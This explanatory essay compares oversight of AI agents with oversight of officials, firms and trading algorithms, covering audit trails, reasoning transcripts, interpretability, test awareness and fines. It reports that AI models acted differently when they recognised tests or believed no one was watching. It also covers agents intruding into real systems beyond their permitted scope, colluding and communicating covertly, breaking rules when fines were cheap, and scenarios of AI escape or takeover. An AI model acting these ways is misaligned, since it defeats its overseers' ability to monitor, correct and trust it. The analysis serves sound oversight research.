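After a failure, investigators can start copies of an AI agent from the same point and change one thing at a time, as Anthropic did when it added clues to its reruns of the intrusions. Citigroup's trader cannot repeat the morning of the mistaken order without remembering it, so investigators cannot test in the same way whether a working price feed would have prevented the mistake. Olken needed hundreds of villages to learn how audits affected officials in Indonesia, whereas researchers studying an AI agent can compare hundreds of reruns of a single case.

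A correction can also reach every copy at once. Wells Fargo had to change the habits of thousands of employees, whereas a developer that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for all its customers in a day. But the correction may contain a new fault, which would spread just as widely, so it is safer to apply it to a few instances first and repeat the tests. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot correct copies that others have already downloaded.

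## Is an AI agent harder to see into than an official or a firm?

Rerunning a copy shows what an agent does in one situation, but an overseer may want to know more. Suppose the agent on the shop's help line refuses a refund that a customer was owed. The manager may want to see what it did, including the messages it sent and the records it looked up. She may also want to know why it refused, what it would do with other customers, and what it can do, such as whether it could get into the payment system if it tried.

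Overseers of people have never been able to see motives directly. They have relied on outside measurement and on records and testimony, which usually came from the people under investigation. The table compares what an overseer can use in each case.

| What the overseer wants to see | Official | Firm | Trading algorithm | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it did | Files, often written by the official | Accounts and emails, which staff can falsify or delete | Every order, if somebody joins up the records | Every action and output, if the harness logs them |
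| Why | Testimony and memos | Testimony and internal documents | The code, if it is simple enough to read | Written reasoning, reruns and partial readings of the model's internals |
| What it would do elsewhere | Past conduct | Past conduct and surprise inspections | Replays of old data, which leave out other traders' reactions | Thousands of tests, which the model may recognise |
| What it can do | Qualifications and experience | Staff and equipment | Mostly what the code allows | Test results, which may miss hidden abilities |

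An AI agent's actions are easier to see than an official's. The dispute is mainly about whether overseers can also learn the agent's reasons and predict its behaviour.

### What a complete record can show

Exchanges recorded the trades of the flash crash on 6 May 2010 as they happened, but the two American regulators did not publish their main report until 30 September. The records were scattered across systems that were not compatible. One of these, which grew out of paper forms called "blue sheets", covered completed trades but not orders that traders had changed or cancelled. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes combining such sources as slow and prone to error.

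In 2012 the SEC required the exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single database of orders in American shares and options. Brokers and exchanges report each time they receive, pass on, change, cancel or fill an order. Every report carries an identifier, which the database uses to link related reports into a chain. If a broker splits a customer's order for 1,000 shares between two exchanges, a regulator can trace both parts back to the original order. The exchanges reported that the system was fully working in July 2024, 14 years after the crash.

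The trail helps regulators find some kinds of manipulation. For example, a trader might place large sell orders to push the price down, buy at the lower price, and then cancel the sell orders. A list of completed trades would show only the purchase. But a cancelled order looks the same whether the trader changed his mind or never meant to sell, so investigators still have to infer his intention from a pattern of orders or find it in his messages.

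The trail also has gaps. It does not cover futures, so it would not have recorded the E-mini sales that began the 2010 crash. Because of privacy concerns, since January 2026 it no longer has to include customers' names and other account details. Regulators can still use a code to follow one customer's trades across several brokers, but they have to ask a broker who the customer is.

The trail has cost much more than the SEC expected. In 2016 the SEC estimated that running it would cost about $55.8 million a year, but the first budget for 2025 was over $248 million. The budget for 2026 is about $156 million. In November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the trail from the 29 exchanges and associations responsible for it and to fund it with money from Congress, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026).

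The harness around an AI agent can keep an even richer record, including what the model wrote before each action. But each company normally logs only its own agents, so if a customer's agent and a shop's agent misunderstand each other, the shop has only half the record and someone else has the rest. Regulators had the same problem in 2010, even though they could legally demand the missing records.

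### The case that AI is easier to inspect

In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, the legal scholar Caputo argues that AI could make government easier to oversee. Governments need experts to deal with complex technology, but judges, legislators and the public struggle to follow what the experts do. Caputo traces the problem in the United States to the railway commission that Congress created in 1887. Judges could not work out a fair freight rate themselves, so they came to check whether the commission had followed proper procedures and had enough evidence. Procedure became a proxy for good decisions, and it now takes a lot of time and work. Officials recently took three years to change one number in an air pollution standard, and they had to write a 200-page explanation and process 700,000 comments.

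Officials' paperwork records the reasons they give for their decisions, which may not be the actual ones. Psychologists have found that people often misreport what influenced their judgement, so an examiner who rejects a disability claim may not know her real reasons.

An AI system can also produce a plausible but false explanation, as Caputo acknowledges. He suggests testing explanations against the system's behaviour in similar cases. Suppose a program refuses someone benefits and cites a missing payslip. An overseer can rerun the case with the payslip included. If the program still refuses, something else was enough to cause the refusal.

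Researchers can also examine the inside of a model. Caputo calls AI systems "mechanistically inspectable in ways that human brains are not", and hopes that courts could one day learn whether a system really considered an objection from the public. Since extra copies of a model are cheap to run, an auditing AI could check every decision rather than only the sample that human reviewers can check.

The whole proposal depends on the cost of audits. Caputo thinks the cost of overseeing government has historically grown at least as fast as its complexity, and that AI has to break this pattern. A simple way to write his condition is

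cost of oversight = *k* × complexity^*a*

where *k* is a constant and *a* has to be less than 1. If *a* is 1, a system that is 100 times more complex costs 100 times as much to audit. If *a* is 0.5, it costs only ten times as much. Caputo expects costs to grow slowly because checking an answer is generally cheaper than producing it, and because auditors can reuse a well-designed audit. He accepts that if audit costs rise in proportion to the complexity of the models, his proposal fails and merely adds another layer of procedure.

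The Consolidated Audit Trail offers a rough comparison. The 2016 plan expected about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the trail received 154 trillion in 2024, more than ten times as many. The first 2025 budget was about 4.4 times the expected cost. Together, these ratios would put *a* at roughly 0.6. This is encouraging, but it measures the cost of collecting and storing records, and a large volume of records is not the same as complexity.

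Understanding why an agent acted as it did seems harder to do with little work than searching its records. After the intrusions by Claude models during security tests, Anthropic could scan its transcripts automatically. But to work out why the models had acted as they did, its researchers read long transcripts, questioned the models, reran parts of the incidents and examined the models' internals. They still found no single root cause for the biased reasoning of Claude Mythos 5, the model whose behaviour worried them most.

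### Can an overseer trust an agent's written reasons?

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This gives overseers an apparent record of motives, which they never had for people. In 2026 Anthropic found that it had relied on such a record too much. In July the company said its Claude models had apparently believed the systems they attacked were simulated, citing the models' repeated written statements. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written.

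By then there were several reasons to doubt what Mythos 5 said. When it found signs that it was on the real internet, it sometimes wrote that its next step would work whether its surroundings were real or simulated. Its answers to later questions were inconsistent, and it admitted possible harm more readily when investigators told it that no outside observer would see those answers. An examination of its internals gave weak evidence that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state.

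Overseers should treat a chain of thought as useful evidence that they need to check against something else. A court would be similarly wary of a witness whose story depended on who was listening.

There may also be less of this evidence in future. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, changed direction partly because more of a model's thinking may take place without appearing in its written reasoning (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 3 December 2026). Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has similarly reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Reid and colleagues had warned in August that some ways of overseeing agents rely on features of current models that might not last.

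Older trading programs were easier to explain than modern AI models. Knight Capital's code contained the full reason for its behaviour, which investigators could find by reading it. An AI model's weights also determine how it responds to an input, but nobody can yet read them that way.

### What happens when a model notices the test

Tests are the main way to learn how an agent will behave elsewhere, but they lose much of their value if the agent acts differently when it is being tested, as Volkswagen's cars did. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team's work at Google DeepMind, Nanda describes this happening with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. It showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, but researchers then realised that it was much better than its predecessors at recognising tests.

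Anthropic's researchers found a simple way to interfere with this recognition. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded the activations for a prompt about being in a test and for a prompt about talking to a real user, then took the difference:

**d** = activations for the test prompt − activations for the real-user prompt

Subtracting **d** from the model's activations while it worked seemed to stop it from treating the situation as a test, so the researchers could rerun their tests. Volkswagen's regulators could have done something similar if they had known how to switch off the steering check.

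A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, looked for such cases by training two language models together. One describes activations in ordinary language, and the other tries to reconstruct them from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activations.

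The researchers applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model had recognised that it was being tested but had not written this down. Someone who read only its written reasoning would have missed them. The descriptions could still be misleading, because accurate reconstruction is only a proxy for truthfulness. The researchers therefore checked their case studies with other methods.

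Even a bad test result can be hard to interpret if the model recognizes that it is being tested. When Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The experiment cannot show whether they would have stopped on the real internet or wrongly made the same argument there, as Mythos 5 had.

Tests can also fail because nobody thought to include the right situation. Anthropic's tests before release gave no warning of misbehaviour as serious as the real intrusions. None of them included a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of a real system with signs of a simulation. Good behaviour in one situation also may not carry over to another, since Lindsey reports that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

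People, too, behave differently when observed, as managers at some English hospitals did. Inspectors can visit people unannounced. The nearest equivalent for AI agents is to review a random sample of their ordinary work, which avoids the problem of artificial tests but reveals a rare failure only after it has happened.

### How much can researchers see inside a model?

Researchers have had some success detecting particular kinds of behaviour from a model's internals. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies gaming and that the company has built detectors for it. Goodfire sells tools for examining models, so it has an interest in the result, but it has published the research behind the claim. Employers have no comparable way to detect a clerk gaming a bonus.

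A complete explanation of a model is much further away. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to break models into understandable parts and describe how they worked together. Lindsey says it now concentrates on work likely to improve safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring activations and investigating the causes of bad behaviour. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had already moved away from attempting near-complete reverse-engineering of models. Nanda points out that the ambitious research contributed nothing to the success with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which needed only a subtraction.

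His team had also spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a method for splitting activations into separate concepts. They worked well for suggesting explanations that researchers had not expected, but simpler methods worked better when researchers already knew which concept to look for. An overseer looking for a known problem, such as gaming, is therefore in a better position than one who wants proof that a model has no hidden problems.

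The same difficulty affects judgements about what a model can do. Passing a test shows that a model has an ability, but a model that fails may still have it. Developers sometimes train models to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, then test whether they can still answer questions about it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous facts about cybersecurity, and found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

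Shone and Dunlap discovered this by examining individual neurons, the small computing units inside a model. They also found that comparing neurons before and after extra training helped an auditor identify hidden behaviours. Neither method works from a model's answers alone, and the models they studied had published weights.

People know only part of what happens inside a model, but that is still more than anyone knows about what happens inside an official's brain. However, overseers know from long experience what officials tend to want, such as promotion or an easier job, so they can guess where to look for trouble. They have much less experience with AI agents, and a new model may behave differently from the last.

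Access is also unequal. The developer of a model can examine its activations, but a company that uses the model over the internet usually sees only what the model writes and does. Without access to the activations, the company has to rely on the developer's account of why an agent misbehaved, much as regulators relied for over a year on Volkswagen's explanations of its emissions. Caputo expects suppliers to resist audits by citing trade secrets. He wants government contracts to guarantee the right to audit, and courts to examine confidential material without making it public. He also argues that a system too secret for anyone to evaluate should not make decisions that affect people's rights.

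## Do rewards and penalties restrain an AI agent, even a more capable one?

An overseer who learns that an agent has misbehaved still has to change its behavior. The manager of the shop's help line can threaten a clerk's bonus, job or reputation. But an AI agent owns nothing and has no career, and whatever aims it has come from its training and instructions.

### What can an overseer take away?

Law and economics offer three main ways to control an agent: incentives, monitoring and enforcement. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) doubts that any of them will work well on AI agents.

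Incentives align an agent's self-interest with the overseer's, but an AI agent may have no self-interest. Developers could perhaps train an agent to value its own money, but it would then have a reason to favour itself over the person it works for, which is the problem incentives are supposed to solve. Kolt also thinks AI agents fail more often through incompetence than disloyalty, as when a customer service agent gets a company's policy wrong. That was a reasonable description in early 2025, but it fits the intrusions of 2026 less well, because the Claude models involved were skilled enough to break into real companies' systems.

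Monitoring has the familiar problems of speed and scale, and somebody still has to act on what it finds. Kolt adds that it is odd to rely on people to check a system that a company bought because it outperforms people.

Enforcement usually means dismissal, legal penalties or damage to reputation. A company can shut an agent down, but this may be costly if the business depends on it. Fines and prison wouldn't deter an agent that values neither money nor freedom. Training an agent to value its freedom would make control harder, because the agent would then have a reason to resist being shut down.

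Rauba and colleagues are more hopeful and want developers to borrow from mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people produce a desired result. Such rules can limit what is allowed or reward and penalize what happens. Kolt's doubts about incentives apply only to rewards and penalties, not to hard limits such as a spending cap.

Another option is to penalise the people behind the agent. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) favours this because sanctions and reputations are less effective on agents that an operator can copy or replace. A fine gives the owner a reason to fix the agent, but the owner still has to work out how.

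Developers can use training to reward and penalise a model, as employers use pay with their staff. But a clerk who loses a bonus may learn only to hide his mistakes, and penalties in training can have a similar effect on a model. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) compares studies in which such penalties sometimes removed misbehaviour and sometimes only concealed it.

### When an agent knows about a fine

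A fine can influence an agent that doesn't care about money if it works for somebody who does. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested this with 12 language models. Each acted as a company's purchasing assistant, told to keep costs down, and had to choose a supplier of printer toner. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800 but lacked an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and was slower.

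When the instructions said that state rules required a certified supplier but mentioned no penalty, ten of the models always complied. When the researchers added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4 31B, while five models still always complied. Mentioning the small fine reduced compliance in half the models when the instructions described the regulation more neutrally.

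The fine equalled what the company would save by breaking the rule, so even a certain fine would only have cancelled the saving. If the chance of an audit was 10%, the expected cost was just $240. Okamoto and colleagues compare the result to a study of daycare centres, in which parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine. The parents seem to have treated the fine as a price. When the fine was $7,200 and an audit was likely, Gemini 3 Flash went back to complying every time.

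News of enforcement against others also increased compliance. Under the neutral wording and the small fine, Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance rose from 8% to 92% when it learned that another company had been fined. News of audits had a similar effect on Brazilian municipalities with a local radio station. But when the employee making the request mentioned an urgent deadline, every model complied in 9% of runs or fewer under the same wording and fine.

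Each combination of conditions had only 25 runs, so small differences between the percentages mean little. Most of the models were also well behind the leading ones of late 2026. The agents responded only to a description of a penalty that somebody else would pay, so the experiment does not show what happens after an agent's decisions start to cost its company money.

### Fining firms that divide a market

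Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested actual fines in a simulated market. In each run, two AI agents managed rival firms that could make the same two products. Every round, each agent decided how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose. The agents were instructed to maximise long-run profit. They could not message each other but could see past prices, output and market shares.

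Firms in such a market can reduce competition by dividing it, with each making nearly all of a different product. The researchers measured this partly by summing the squares of the firms' market shares for each product. An equal split gives 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, a 90–10 split gives 0.82, and a monopoly gives 1. The researchers also measured how far each firm specialised. They compared both measures with those expected of competing firms with the same costs, and graded each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe).

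They compared three arrangements. In the first, the agents had no rule against collusion. In the second, their instructions included a ban on coordinating output and dividing the market, and a warning that the authorities might be monitoring them, but there were no penalties. In the third, separate software enforced a "governance graph", a public list of the statuses a firm can have (active, warned, fined or suspended), the evidence that moves it from one to another, and the ways it can regain good standing. A simple program looked for signs of collusion in the market data. Fines started at 35% of a firm's profit for the round and rose to 75% and then 100%.

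The researchers used a standard condition for deterrence:

*p* × *S* ≥ gain from colluding

where *p* is the chance that collusion leads to a penalty and *S* is the size of the penalty. If collusion earns a firm an extra $300 a round and the authorities catch it half the time, the penalty has to cost at least $600. A written ban with no penalty has an *S* of zero, so a firm that cares only about profit has no reason to obey it.

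| Result over 90 runs | No rule | Written ban only | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Average grade (0 to 4) | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |

The governance graph reduced the average grade in all six pairings of models. The written ban had no consistent effect. It lowered the average from 3.2 to 2.4 when both firms used Grok-4 Fast, but raised it from 2.9 to 3.6 when both used GPT-5 Mini.

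Written rules do sometimes restrain AI agents. A firm rule about certified suppliers usually worked when the instructions did not mention a fine, and naming the forbidden files nearly ended the gaming in the tests by Roth and colleagues. Rules may work better in these cases because choosing a supplier or opening a file is a single act that an agent can easily recognise as forbidden, whereas a market can become divided over many rounds of decisions that each look like ordinary business.

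It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the fines. Under the governance graph, each firm also received a notice every round with its current status and advice to "diversify across commodities". The written ban also prohibited specialising, but gave the agents no feedback on their compliance. Giving some firms the same notices without fines would show how much the fines mattered.

The software imposed 427 fines and 303 warnings, and took action in 81 of the 90 runs, so the published threat alone rarely kept firms from crossing the thresholds. The detector and the final grades used much the same measures. A firm could learn to improve its grade by spreading production across both products, while still restricting its output of each to keep prices high. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues accept that firms might game the fixed thresholds. Total profits fell by about 16%, but fines may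 explain some of that, so we can't tell how much customers gained.

In a companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) prefer outside incentives to relying on training, because training may leave a model with aims that its developers did not intend, and a capable model might treat written principles as optional. They want to arrange the model's surroundings so that following the rules is its best option. But the fines in the experiment worked on agents told to maximise profit. If designers don't know what an agent is pursuing, they don't know which penalties would deter it.

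*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes a simulated town where AI agents could report crimes such as theft and intimidation, and software punished the offenders. One agent, whose profile asked it to "manufacture productive conflict", committed 86% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 punishments. In its written reasoning, it treated being reported as more of the conflict its profile called for. Punished agents typically committed their next crime one hour of game time later. When software blocked the crimes instead of punishing them, none took place.

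Hyland-Wood and colleagues work for a company that develops such blocking software, and nearly all the punishments fell on a single agent running on one model, so the study can't show how often punishment fails. But it does show that a penalty may be useless if it doesn't take away anything the agent was instructed to pursue.

### Do losses grow faster than gains as agents get smarter?

In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described how society might gradually lose control to AI systems that pursue easily measured goals. Companies would raise profits by manipulating customers, and police forces would reduce complaints while creating a false sense of security. Systems that sought influence would also tend to spread, and people would eventually be unable to correct them.

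The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that research on agency gives no reason to expect this. Agents whose actions are partly hidden can earn "agency rents", meaning more than the overseer would need to pay them if she could see everything. Hanson finds it plausible that rents and other agency losses grow roughly in proportion to the work done. Suppose an agent produces 100 and the overseer loses 10%, so she keeps 90. If a more capable agent produces 200 and she still loses 10%, she keeps 180. She would be worse off with the more capable agent only if she lost more than 55%.

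Hanson adds that economic models usually assume perfectly rational agents, who are in a sense infinitely smart, yet the losses in these models are typically modest. He doubts that a 12-year-old monarch would be worse off with cleverer advisers. The literature identifies conditions that make agency problems worse, such as hidden actions, noisy results and agents that coordinate easily, but Hanson says it has not found that intelligence by itself makes agents more troublesome.

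Another AI researcher, Stuart Armstrong, answered with examples of real child monarchs overthrown by their own officials. Richard III, the protector of 12-year-old Edward V of England, deposed him and probably had him killed. In Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, the chief administrator deposed a ten-year-old king after 36 days. Armstrong argued that economists mostly study situations in which courts enforce contracts and punish serious betrayal. Hanson's conclusion therefore depends on institutions or rivals being able to restrain the agent, and they may be unable to restrain a very capable AI system.

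Like any list of scandals, Armstrong's examples of betrayed child rulers don't show how often betrayal happens. Advisers and generals deposed plenty of adult rulers too, so to learn whether a wider gap in ability makes betrayal more likely, we would need to know whether child rulers lost their thrones more often than adults. The examples do support his point about enforcement, since none of the child rulers could take their protector to court.

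Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson investigated the dispute in 2020 and consulted economists who study contracts. They concluded that existing models neither contradict nor support the main AI risk scenarios. Christiano told them that his scenario did not require unusually large agency rents. AI agents could collect ordinary rents for years and later use their accumulated influence against people. Agency models estimate how much an agent gains, but not what it does with the gains.

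The models are also poorly suited to studying disasters that an AI system causes by doing something nobody expected, because they usually assume that the overseer knows every action available to the agent, even if she can't see which one it takes. Models in which the agent reasons better than the overseer are very rare, and Carlier and Davidson found only two. Many of the models Hanson had in mind assume that both parties are perfectly rational, so they can't show what happens as the gap in reasoning ability widens.

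Hanson replied in the comments that people can accuse any theory of relying on unproven assumptions. He had only said that anyone who expects AI to be radically different should have to argue for that view. He added that economists would have good reason to model overseers' ignorance of possible actions if it caused many real agency failures. A simple model can also be useful when its conclusions follow almost directly from its assumptions, as with supply and demand.

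Hanson is right that a general complaint about assumptions proves little, but these assumptions exclude the features that the two sides disagree about. The modest losses in the models are therefore weak evidence about much smarter agents. The models don't support the pessimists either. In Baker's model of distorted measures, for example, greater ability increases losses and gains in the same proportion, unless gaming the measure becomes easier faster than honest work does.

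AI agents have taken surprising actions, although the known losses have been small. The intrusions by Claude models, for example, went beyond anything Anthropic expected from its tests. Agents have also coordinated with each other, which is one of the conditions on Hanson's own list. According to Törnberg, in July 2026 about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal security tests found an unauthorised way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the intrusion into Hugging Face's systems. If agents can cooperate this easily, an overseer can't rely on competition to restrain them.

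Carlier and Davidson also suggested studying rulers and their guards, since guards have sometimes killed the people they protected. This looks like a better comparison than an ordinary employment contract, because a guard can remove the person who would enforce the penalty. A useful study would cover rulers whose guards stayed loyal as well as the famous cases of rulers killed by their guards. It could test, for instance, whether rulers were safer when they divided their guards into rival units. Dividing AI agents this way might work less well if every unit runs the same model.

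### Institutions that need people

The need for people's cooperation also restrained all the human institutions in this comparison. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this need is a large part of why states and firms serve people as well as they do. People can influence institutions deliberately, through voting and boycotts, but a state also depends on its citizens to run the economy, pay taxes and serve in the army. It therefore has reasons to educate them and give them some say, and even an autocratic government needs some popular support. Companies need workers and customers, and those customers mostly earn their money by working.

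If AI systems can do most of this work, those reasons become weaker. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less need to keep its citizens content, and a company staffed by AI agents is less vulnerable to strikes. Competition pushes firms to keep replacing people even if their managers would rather not. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these effects would reinforce one another, because companies could use their growing wealth to influence the laws meant to protect people. This could happen even if every AI agent did exactly what its owner wanted.

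The older failures suggest a more immediate version of the problem. Employees helped expose Volkswagen's emissions cheating and many other corporate frauds. If AI agents had done the same jobs, there might have been nobody to come forward. Developers could train agents to report wrongdoing, but owners might prefer agents that don't.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose influence. AI development depends on chip factories, power stations and a stable government, all of which still need many people. If people's loss of income or influence caused serious unrest, the unrest might slow the AI progress that was displacing them.

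People may also be able to protect their position while they still have influence. A government that can fund itself without its citizens' work may or may not stay responsive to them. Many oil states are autocracies, but Norway, which also earns a great deal from oil, was a democracy before it found any and has remained one. Norway's example suggests that it helps to establish strong rights and institutions before the money arrives. However, unlike oil, AI agents might replace the officials, soldiers and police who carry out a government's orders and can refuse them.
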